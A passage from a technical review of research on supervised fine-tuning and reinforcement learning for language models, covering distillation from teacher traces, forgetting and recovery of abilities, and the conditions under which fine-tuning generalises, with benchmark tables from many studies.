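Two further experiments tested whether the extra branches were useful. In the first, the researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and trained new students on the shortened traces. Students trained on gpt-oss traces lost much more accuracy than those trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces, some of which improved on individual benchmarks. This suggests that many of DeepSeek-R1's steps did not help reach the answer.

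In the second, they removed the traces with the highest share of branching words. Removing the top 10% raised the Qwen2.5-7B student's average from 49.5 to 51.3, and removing the top half raised Qwen3-8B's from 57.4 to 59.6. Removing the longest traces lowered both students' scores, so the gain did not come from shorter training text. But filtering closed less than half of the gap to the gpt-oss students. Either branching explains only part of that gap, or counting words such as "Alternatively" is a crude way to detect branching.

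These students learned more from the traces that were harder for them to predict, so familiar text may not always make the best training data.

### Training examples that remain unlearned

The average loss can also fall while the model fails to learn some examples at all. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 models until the loss had settled, then tested them on their own training data. They turned each demonstration into a multiple-choice question, with the original response as the correct option, and ran the model on it five times. An example counted as unlearned if the model got it wrong in all five runs.

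Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the examples remained unlearned. An example counted as unlearned only if the model missed it all five times. A model guessing at random among four options would do that about 24% of the time ($0.75^5$), so most examples on which a model merely guesses would not be counted. However, the models had practised writing answers, not choosing between options, and some may have failed because the format had changed.

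Xue and colleagues sorted the unlearned examples by cause.

| Cause | Share of unlearned examples |
|---|---|
| The base model lacks knowledge that the example requires | 18.7% |
| Later training overwrote what the model had learned | 17.4% |
| The model trained too little on a rare or complex pattern | 14.6% |
| Examples in the dataset contradict one another | 14.1% |
| The example contradicts what the base model learned in pretraining | 13.2% |

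These shares add up to only 78%. The evidence for the first cause is the most informative. On medical questions, increasing the passes through the data from 2 to 10 raised the share of knowledge gaps the model filled from 65.3% to 66.8%. The share reached 82.1% when the researchers continued pretraining on background documents about the missing topics before fine-tuning. Results in law, technology and finance were similar. Repeating a demonstration makes the model more likely to produce its wording but adds no new information about the subject.

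The order of the data mattered too. In a summarisation task, the overlap between the model's summaries and the reference summaries was 0.41 for the first tenth of the training data and 0.61 for the last tenth. Shuffling the data and repeating examples that the model had begun to forget raised the overlap for the first tenth to 0.53.

These causes show that a student can fail to learn from a demonstration for reasons unrelated to style. Contradictory answers, for instance, would be a problem even if every teacher wrote exactly like the student. Because these causes concern whole examples, they do not show that style tokens kept the student from learning the decisive ones.

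### Demonstrations add paths, and rewards remove them

Writing SFT as RL also suggests that the two should affect a model's mistakes differently. SFT never shows the model its own wrong attempts. It raises the probability of the demonstrated output and lowers that of every other output in proportion to its current probability, whether that output is right or wrong. RL scores the model's own attempts, so it can act on the particular mistakes the model makes.

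*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) compared public models with the same base but different later training. The SFT models were DeepSeek's student models. The researchers sampled 256 answers per problem from each model, grouped answers with similar text, and counted the groups of right and wrong answers separately. The table shows the average number of groups per problem for 1.5-billion-parameter models on two mathematics competitions and for 7-billion-parameter models on HumanEval, a programming test.

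| Training | AIME 2024: right | Wrong | AMC 2023: right | Wrong | HumanEval: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.4 | 88.2 | 15.1 | 52.3 | 23.6 | 54.4 |
| RL | 3.3 | 46.1 | 8.0 | 21.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| SFT | 22.2 | 82.2 | 26.4 | 36.1 | 48.9 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 | 16.8 | 7.6 | 26.6 | 3.5 |

RL alone reduced the variety of both right and wrong answers, while SFT greatly increased the variety of right answers. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that SFT preserves wrong paths. This fits the AIME 2024 results well but fits poorly with the programming results, where SFT cut the number of wrong groups from 54.4 to 8.4.

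The path counts reflect accuracy as well as variety, because a model that solves more problems has more correct answers to group and fewer incorrect ones. The grouping also relied on shared strings of characters, so two answers that used the same method in different words could count as separate paths. DeepSeek's students write long, varied traces, so some of their extra paths may be the same method worded differently.

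A second analysis depended less on exact wording. The researchers used a text-embedding model to sort sentences with similar meanings into 2,000 kinds of reasoning step, then ranked the kinds by how often they appeared in each model's reasoning. Frequency fell with rank $R$ roughly in proportion to $e^{-\lambda R}$. RL made $\lambda$ about 2.5 times as large, concentrating the reasoning in a few kinds of step, while SFT reduced it to about a third, spreading the reasoning over many. For example, if the frequency halved every 10 ranks in a base model, it would halve every 4 ranks after RL and every 30 after SFT.

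This spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT only teaches a few stock phrases. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because the SFT and RL models learned from different data and the SFT models had a much stronger teacher. Matsutani and colleagues repeated the SFT part on a small public dataset with one trace per problem and found the same pattern, but the SFT and RL data still differed.

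### Does learning the style get in the way of the ability?

It follows from the mathematics that the training objective treats all tokens equally, gives no reward for correct answers worded differently from the demonstration, and pushes harder on unlikely tokens. Experiments have measured which tokens have a high loss, how a teacher's branching passes to its students, and how many examples stay unlearned. It is still a conjecture that learning a teacher's style prevents a student from learning the teacher's ability, since a student might learn both.

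In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) test the conjecture most directly. They split the SFT loss into one part for style tokens and another for capability tokens, such as code and numbers. They expect the style part to be harmless when the student is a base model, which picks up a style easily. They think the conflict arises when the student is already a reasoning model with its own style.

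The student was Qwen3-8B and the teacher was gpt-oss-120b. The two models took turns writing each trace so that it would have the teacher's content in the student's style. The student wrote the connecting phrases and the teacher wrote the substance, and small classifiers ended each turn where one kind of text changed to the other. The student then trained on up to 80,000 programming examples of each type.

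| Training text | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Written entirely by the teacher | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's final answer | 24.4 | 12.5 |
| Written by the student from the teacher's answer | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Teacher's substance, student's phrases | 36.7 | 25.4 |

Training on the teacher's own text made the student worse at programming, while training on the mixed text made it much better. The student also wrote the final answers in the mixed text, but the third row shows that this change alone was not enough. These results support the conjecture for students that already reason at length.

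Training on text in a familiar style did not always help. The student also got worse after training on text it had written itself with access to the teacher's answer, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

The experiment also changed more than style. Each model continued from what the other had just written, so a phrase from the student could redirect the teacher's reasoning. Huang and colleagues classify words such as "wait" and "but" as irrelevant to the task, whereas the comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss lists "Wait" among the words that mark logical transitions. If those words do steer the reasoning, the student influenced the direction of each reasoning trace as well as its style.

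## Is ability lost after fine-tuning destroyed or only suppressed?

Huang and colleagues blamed a mismatch in style between teacher and student when training on a stronger teacher's text made their student worse at programming. They had first suspected poor answers from the teacher, prompts that were too simple, or leaked test questions. If they are right about style, the student may still have its old ability but fail to use it. Researchers can test this by briefly training the student on text that could not teach the ability. If the score quickly recovers, the original training had suppressed the ability without destroying it.

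### Training on another model's chat answers

In informal experiments published online in 2026, researchers fine-tuned several student models on off-model data, meaning text from a different model. In this case, the text was ordinary chat answers to requests from the public Alpaca dataset. The researchers then tested each student on 200 problems each from MMLU, MATH-500, a set of olympiad problems, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about its answer.

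Students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some scored much lower on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems. An MMLU answer takes one token, whereas the mathematics problems usually need a long written solution. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference, so bad worked examples were not the cause. The drop varied greatly between student-teacher pairs. On 200 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so small differences between pairs could easily be due to chance.

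Fine-tuning can impair instruction following. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general scores by 33.2 points on average. On one test, the share of correct mathematical answers rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped obeying added constraints such as writing only in lowercase.

### Four explanations for the loss

Qwen students lost ability even after training on answers from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so a weak teacher isn't necessary for the damage to occur. A line fitted to all the teacher-student pairs also predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student were equally good. A weak teacher may make the damage worse, but the fit depended heavily on the Llama models, which were poor at mathematics and tended to harm their students. Without them, the correlation between the gap in ability and the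 loss fell to 0.389.

Another possibility is that fitting surprising text pushes the model's parameters in harmful directions. But in the chat experiments, the perplexity of the teacher's text only weakly predicted how much ability the students lost. Training on a teacher's lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm than training on chat answers, even though the lists were harder for the students to predict.

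Other results suggest a larger role for how improbable the training text is under the student model. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, had different models rewrite the same answers and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student on each version. The student scored 73% to 74% on GPQA Diamond before training. It scored 67% to 69% after training on its own rewrites or those of a larger Qwen model, but only 57% to 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Scores were higher when the text was more probable under the student. For a 32-billion-parameter student trained on text from Claude Opus, excluding the 5% most improbable tokens from the training loss raised the GPQA score from 48.0% to 63.3%.

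These findings may be compatible if surprise matters mainly where it signals an unfamiliar style. A surprising word in an explanation may belong to the teacher's way of reasoning, but a list of numbers contains no reasoning to copy.

The third explanation is that SFT adds something like random noise to the parameters. To test it, the researchers trained students on an equal mixture of their own answers, labelled "mode A", and the teacher's answers, labelled "mode B". At test time, students did well on mathematics with the mode A label and badly with the mode B label. Noise in the parameters should have hurt both scores. The same parameters produced both, so the ability was still there. The experiment does not show that the ability would survive equally well without the student's own answers in the mixture, since training on them may have protected it.

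The researchers favour the fourth explanation, that training forces the student to divide up problems, check steps and write out its working in a style it cannot use well. Qwen models, for instance, normally set out mathematics with LaTeX and headings, but stopped doing so after training on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Developers had used RL to train the students to reason better in their own style, not in Llama's.

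### Bringing the old style back

If a change in style caused the drop in scores, restoring the original style should raise them again. The researchers took student models trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers and trained them again on a few chat answers that the same students had written before the first round. This usually brought mathematics scores back quickly, although the chat requests were unrelated to the tests. The researchers consider this their best evidence that style is the cause.

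Starting a damaged Qwen student's solution with some of the original Qwen model's text also helped. The student's score rose much faster than the scores of Llama models given the same openings. If the openings had helped only by giving away part of the solution, the Llama models should have improved about as much.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained two Qwen3 models on off-model answers with reasoning switched off, then tested them with it switched on. The models kept their ability, which is consistent with the harm coming from changes to how a model reasons. But leaving reasoning out of the training data has its own risk. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on examples with empty or missing reasoning soon stopped producing valid reasoning traces, even as its accuracy on the trained subject improved. Sheikh (2026) notes in *Fine Until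 Fine-Tuned Further* that in several of those settings, accuracy stayed high whenever the model produced a valid trace. This suggests that training reduced the model's tendency to reason more than its ability to do so.

Another experiment used inoculation prompting, which trains the model with a prompt that already brings out an unwanted trait, then removes the prompt at test time. Fitting the data then requires less change to the model's normal behaviour. Here the prompt contained ten of Llama's chat answers, either in the system prompt or as earlier turns of the conversation. It reduced the damage in a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, but helped less with Llama-70B and a small Qwen model. A control prompt with ten of a Qwen model's answers never prevented the damage, so where inoculation worked, the prompt had to show the teacher's style.

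One result complicates this account. Although pirate speech is unfamiliar, student models trained on their own answers written in it lost little ability, except on IFEval, which penalises some features of that style. A style may therefore do harm by changing how reasoning is organised, which a change of vocabulary may leave intact.

Recovery was not always complete. RL on olympiad problems restored some students' scores but not others'. When the researchers gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model up to 64 attempts per problem, the gap between its damaged and original versions narrowed but did not close. Most of the experiments used LoRA, whose effects may be easier to reverse than those of full training. Qwen students that underwent full training showed broadly the same pattern and recovered completely. Llama-70B lost ability under both labels in the two-mode experiment and recovered only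 partly.

### When missing answers hide a loss of accuracy

A model can also score lower because it never reaches an answer. De la Fuente and Conmy found that Qwen3-32B gave a readable final answer in 98% of GPQA attempts before training on Claude's text and in about 71% after full training on it. Allowing longer responses did not help. The trained model was also less accurate than the original on the questions it finished, so missing answers did not explain the whole loss.

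Lower accuracy on finished questions still does not prove that training destroyed any ability. Including 2,956 of the student's own answers to generic requests in the training mixture raised a LoRA-trained student's score from 48.0% to 68.7%, close to the original model's 70%. In a separate run, training on such answers afterwards brought the score to 71.2%. Who wrote the answers mattered, since a single run with Sonnet's answers to the same requests scored only 38.9%.

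The evidence is mostly limited to GPQA. MMLU scores did not clearly differ between training on the student's own text and training on another model's. On 400 math problems, both kinds of training lowered the score by similar amounts, which fits poorly with the large math losses in the chat experiments.

### Recovery after heavier training

A few thousand chat answers may be too little training to destroy an ability. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a model fine-tuned on far more data, the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2. Its developers had trained Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, in which a program called Lean checks every proof. In a standard test, Qwen3-32B made correct tool calls on 89.4% of tasks before this training and 4.6% after it.

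The team then trained the model on 100 trajectories in which an agent searched a library of theorems and used what it found in a proof. The model's score on the general test rose to 83.8%, even though the trajectories contained none of the test's tools and used a different format for calls. A hundred examples from one domain could hardly have taught general tool use from scratch. However, the model went through the examples 128 times. Qwen3-32B, the specialised model's own base, had also written the tool-using part of each one, so the model was relearning its base's habits.

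Sheikh shows that a recovery test can easily give the wrong answer. He trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 579 of its own correct solutions, about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both solved about 95% of held-out mathematics problems. He then trained both copies for 20 more steps on everyday instructions, using a high learning rate, which makes each step larger. The first copy's score fell to 59.3%, while the second's stayed at 94.7%. After 20 steps on puzzles with bare answers, the scores were 22.5% and 94.8%. A third copy, trained on a new solution each time one of the 579 problems was repeated, was unharmed, so the fragility came from repeating the same text.

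When the damaged model stopped early, adding "Wait" recovered 41% of the loss caused by training on the instructions and 6.5% of the loss caused by the puzzles. Sheikh had decided in advance to count the ability as lost if less than half was recovered. But five steps of training on solutions to new problems closed 98% of the gap left by the instructions. Twenty steps on reasoning traces with almost no mathematics closed 98% of that gap and 97% of the gap left by the puzzles. So a prompt's failure to restore an ability is weak evidence that the ability is gone.

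The base model could already do all this mathematics before any fine-tuning. Sheikh also taught the model a new skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a token limit. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to as much as 66.3%, but the later instruction training wiped out the skill, whether or not the solutions had been repeated. This is a single artificial task, but the result suggests that abilities from pretraining may survive when newly taught ones do not.

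### Facts that disappear and return

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, so that they would know exactly what it had stored before fine-tuning. They then taught it to answer questions about those people. When they began training it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

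The team retrained the model on half of the old people and tested it on the other half. The retraining could not supply the missing facts, because it included none of the people in the test. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when the team retrained the model as it stood after those first 150 steps, and to 96% when they retrained it as it stood at the end of training on the new people. The model had kept almost all of the facts and had only lost the ability to recall them.

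Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how such facts could become hidden. In their simplified network, a vector represents the subject of each fact $i$:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is a part that all subjects share, $e_i$ is specific to one subject, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shared part. Training on new facts changes the network's internal representation $h_a$ of an old fact at a rate of approximately

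$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on which old fact $a$ is, so all the old representations move together.

Suppose that, for an old question, the network gives the right answer a score of 5, another old answer 3 and a new answer 1. If the common movement adds 6 to the score of every new answer, the new answer ranks first with 7. The right answer still scores higher than the other old one, so reversing the movement would put it first again. In this network, a step that rescales the representations does reverse the movement once the network has learned the new facts. A slower change, different for each fact, then permanently erodes the network's knowledge of the old facts.

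The team saw the same sequence in a small language model trained on invented biographies. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly returned without further training on them, and then slowly declined. This happened when the new answers overlapped with those of only one old group, but when they overlapped with both, recall declined without recovering. In a pretrained model, removing one direction from each update restored recall of old facts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* likewise finds that SFT reuses some of a base model's internal features for reasoning and suppresses others.

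### Does a model forget less when it trains on its own text?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared RL with SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained models on one task at a time and measured the average loss of performance on other tasks. In the table, a negative loss is a small improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
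|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | -0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | -0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | -0.3 |

The losses outside the training task include lower scores on two safety tests, so they do not measure ability alone. They also do not show how much a little retraining could recover.

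Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data. A simpler form of RL caused about as little forgetting, and removing the penalty for moving away from the original model usually changed little. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded the gain from ordinary SFT. Training on a model's own text may therefore limit forgetting only while that text resembles what the model currently writes.

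Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's outputs on the new task. They measure the distance between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

In one of their experiments, any even digit counts as a correct label for an image of an even digit. A model shown a 4 might initially give "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" 0.1 and "5" 0.3. RL could raise the two even answers in proportion, to 0.84 and 0.14, for a divergence from the original model of about 0.58. SFT on data where the label is always "8" could change them to 0.02 and 0.96, for a divergence of about 2.63. Both trained models give an even digit 98% of the time, but the SFT model differs much more from the original.

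Divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in language models. SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than RL, which is good evidence that the data matters more than the training method. But the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in Chen and colleagues' experiments. One of Sheikh's models also withstood later training, even though its outputs had moved about three quarters as far as the fragile copy's.

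*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* finds that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general ability while keeping a similar gain on the target task, though it does not always eliminate the loss. Chen and colleagues also saw less forgetting with a smaller rate, but their models then fell short on the target task, even with more passes through the data.

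## Under what conditions does fine-tuning generalise instead of copying the surface?

A model can keep its old abilities and still fail to apply a new one to problems that look different from its training examples. Experiments since *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) suggest that SFT fails in this way under particular conditions and can generalise well under others. The paper's title is the usual slogan for this failure, which many researchers expect of SFT.

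### The case that SFT memorises

Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts both images and text. One task was a card game in which the model uses the values of four cards, once each, to write an equation that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the researchers stated the new rule in the prompt. With a 2, a 4, a 5 and a king, for instance, $10 + 5 \times 2 + 4 = 24$ under the old rule and $13 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 24$ under the new one.

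The other task was finding a place in a city by following written instructions. The model learned to turn using compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use relative ones such as "slightly right". The researchers also changed what the model saw, training it on black cards and New York routes, then testing it on red cards and routes in cities around the world.

All the models began with a round of SFT. The researchers then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation.

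| What changed in the test | After first SFT | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values (images) | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions (text) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions (images) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More SFT lowered every score and made the model worse at recognising the cards in an image, while RL improved both. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT fits the many reasoning tokens and neglects the few that name the cards, which would be another case of frequent tokens dominating the loss.

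Poor navigation alone cannot explain the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%, because random guessing among the relative directions would score higher. The model was probably still giving compass directions, much as trained agents kept using a tool's old name. That would be a serious failure to generalise, but it would not show how much the model had learned about navigation.

In these experiments, RL also benefited from a program that checked each answer and let the model try again. In the card game, RL's gain under the new rule was 6.0 points with ten checks but only 0.5 with one. Without the first round of SFT, RL failed completely because the model's replies were too unstructured to grade. RL could not fix a model that had already had too much SFT.

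Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested the claim on more ordinary tasks. They first compared public models that other groups had trained for reasoning, mostly on mathematics. In their main comparison, all nine SFT models had got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, but four of the five RL models had improved. However, seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which had more of this ability to lose, while all five RL models started from base models.

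Their controlled experiment avoids this problem. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, using either SFT on correct traces from Qwen3-32B or RL that rewarded correct answers. Each row below averages four tests.

| Tests | Before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 (printed as 60.0) |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

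Almost all of SFT's gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6. The programming score fell from 29.7 to 21.9. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after SFT but was 70.0 after RL.

Some of the damage may be due to formatting. On a test of telling facts from fabrications, the SFT model scored 2.3%, far below chance, which suggests that the scoring program often could not find an answer. The SFT model also used its new style where it did not belong. In a resignation email it wrote, 158 tokens had shifted in rank from the base model's, compared with 14 in the RL model's email. The 158 included "Hmm", "Alternatively" and six instances of "Wait".

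These two studies make a strong case because they compare SFT and RL from the same starting point and find the same pattern in games, navigation and general tests. But Chu and colleagues used demonstrations without long reasoning traces, and Huan and colleagues ran SFT for only one and a half passes through the data.

### Longer training and repeated examples

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that such short runs stop at a point where the results are misleading. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with correct traces from Qwen3-32B. After one pass, the model showed a large gain in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere, roughly as Huan and colleagues had found.

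They then continued for eight passes. Scores in programming, science and instruction following fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. The model finished at 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, up from 37.5% before training, and at 68.9% on IFEval, up from 64.2%. But another student, InternLM2.5-20B, ended about four points below its starting score on IFEval.

Response length rose sharply early in training, when scores were at their worst, and then fell as scores recovered. Early versions of the model kept exploring unproductive approaches at great length, while later versions reached more correct answers with shorter traces. The model seems to have copied the form of long reasoning before it learned to use it to solve problems.

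Longer training could help because the model takes more steps or because it sees the same examples again. Ren and colleagues separated these two effects by fixing the number of steps at 640.

| Examples | Examples per step | Passes | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 32 | 1 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 45.4 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
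| 20,000 | 256 | 8 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |

The first two runs processed the same number of examples, counting repeats, so repetition explains the difference between them. Ren and colleagues attribute the further gain in the third run to more varied data, but that run also processed eight times as many examples.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested much heavier repetition in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained three base models for 51,200 steps each, with one example per step, and varied only the number of distinct examples. The table shows average results across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

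| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

The gains stopped at about the point where a model could predict nearly every token of its training text. Olmo3-7B's scores then stayed level, while those of the two Qwen models declined. The loss on unseen demonstrations rose while test scores were still improving, so a developer who used that loss to decide when to stop training would have stopped far too early. Memorising the demonstrations evidently did not prevent the models from solving new problems.

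Much of the improvement came from learning to finish answers. Olmo3-7B models trained for one pass completed only 24% of their answers before running out of space, compared with 89% after 32 passes. If every unfinished answer counts as wrong, very roughly 70% of the single-pass model's finished answers were right, against 44% after 32 passes. The headline scores therefore depend on both reasoning and finishing the answer. This doesn't mean the single-pass model reasons better, since it probably finished mostly the easier problems. Ren and colleagues' result is less open to this objection. Their single-pass model solved 48.0% of AIME 2024, so it must have finished at least that share of its attempts, and repetition still helped.

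Repetition may also have a cost that neither team measured, since repeating the same solutions left Sheikh's model more easily damaged by later training.

Training can go on too long. Ren and colleagues doubled the number of passes to 16 and tried several learning rates. When the rate gradually decreased, as in their main experiments, scores held steady or kept improving. When they kept the rate at its initial value, some scores outside mathematics began to fall late in training. Clear overfitting appeared when they also doubled that constant rate. Scores fell on most tests, including mathematics, and responses grew longer again.

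Yu and colleagues cite a study that found a different order, in which scores on unfamiliar tasks rose first and then declined. The order may differ because the study used different tasks. They also cite evidence that early versions of an SFT model are better starting points for RL, so the best time to stop SFT may depend on what training comes next.

### What the demonstrations contain

Ren and colleagues kept the training schedule fixed and changed the data to find out which demonstrations generalise. One dataset contained only the tidy final solutions, without the traces before them. Another used human solutions to the same problems, which were often short and sometimes skipped steps. A third had long traces for the number puzzle Countdown.

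| Training data | Qwen3-14B: AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | InternLM2.5-20B: AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Mathematics, with traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Mathematics, traces removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 | 5.0 | 17.9 |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
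| Countdown, with traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 2.3 | 22.1 |

Training on the human solutions did not even improve mathematics, and it cut Qwen3-14B's programming score nearly in half. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' low quality. But the better solutions came from Qwen3-32B, a model from the same family as Qwen3-14B, and Chandra and colleagues found that small models can learn less from human text partly because it is harder for them to predict. The shared family cannot fully explain the result, because InternLM2.5-20B is not a Qwen model and also got worse. Still, the experiment changed both the quality of the solutions and who wrote them.

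The Countdown result is more surprising, because its traces contain trial and error, backtracking and checking but no mathematics beyond basic arithmetic, yet training on them nearly tripled Qwen3-14B's score on a hard mathematics competition. Training on solutions without traces also teaches a model how to lay out an answer, but it raised the score by only 2.3 points, so learning layout cannot explain the gain. Qwen3-14B presumably knew the mathematics already and learned to search for a solution and check it. If so, fine-tuning elicited a useful procedure and not only a style.

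InternLM2.5-20B hardly improved on AIME after fine-tuning on the same Countdown traces, perhaps because it had less mathematical knowledge for the training to bring out. But it gained 13 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions.

Training on programming also transferred to mathematics. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on programming traces instead of mathematical ones, it scored 60.3% on AIME 2024, not far below the 66.0% it reached with mathematical traces. It scored 66.9% in programming, compared with 55.1% with mathematical traces.

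Whether the final answers were correct again mattered little. Kopiczko and colleagues sorted traces from Qwen3-8B by whether they reached the right answer and trained a separate copy of Olmo3-7B on each group. After 16 passes, the model trained on wrong-answer traces scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, and the model trained on right-answer traces scored 37.3%. The difference is too small to interpret on a 30-problem test, but there was no sign that training on wrong answers did harm. The researchers suggest that wrong answers tend to come from harder problems, and that training on these may help even when the attempt fails.

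Extra examples helped more when they came from the larger teacher model. With 16 passes over the training data, going from 400 to 1,600 mathematics examples raised Olmo3-7B's average score from 26.1 to 35.5 when the teacher had 8 billion parameters, but only from 20.6 to 20.8 when it had 0.6 billion.

Varied instructions may matter more than any of this for preventing the kind of failure Chu and colleagues found. Their models saw a single rule throughout training, so they could succeed without using the rule in the prompt. Yu and colleagues cite work in which SFT on reasoning traces with diverse prompts generalised better than RL. For models that also take images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap in generalisation between SFT and RL by filtering the SFT data, without changing the training objective.

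### Which students get past the style

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen3 base models on the same mathematical traces. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, improved in almost every area. The 8-billion and 4-billion models recovered from the early dip but gained less. The smallest, with 1.7 billion, improved little or got worse on every test, and its responses were still long at the end of training. It appears to have remained at the stage the larger models passed through.

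Size is only a rough measure of capability. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than any of these models, yet it reached 16.7% on AIME 2024 after training, while Qwen3-8B reached 47.7%. What a model learned in pretraining seems to matter as much as its size.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, found a similar dip by varying the amount of data. They trained nine instruction-tuned models on between 8,000 and 220,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and averaged their scores on three mathematics tests. With 8,000 traces, even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 50% to 45%, but with 32,000 it reached 66%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version needed 32,000 traces to rise slightly above its starting score. Two of the smallest models never recovered. After 220,000 traces, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had fallen from 14% to 11%, and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma from 24% to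 15%.

These results qualify the earlier finding that small students do better with short solutions than with long traces. That experiment used only 7,500 problems, which would put its students near the bottom of the valley.

The models learned the style well before the skill. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5 models reconsidered their work in about 75% of responses, up from below 5%. For the two model sizes that Luo and colleagues describe in detail, those responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others.

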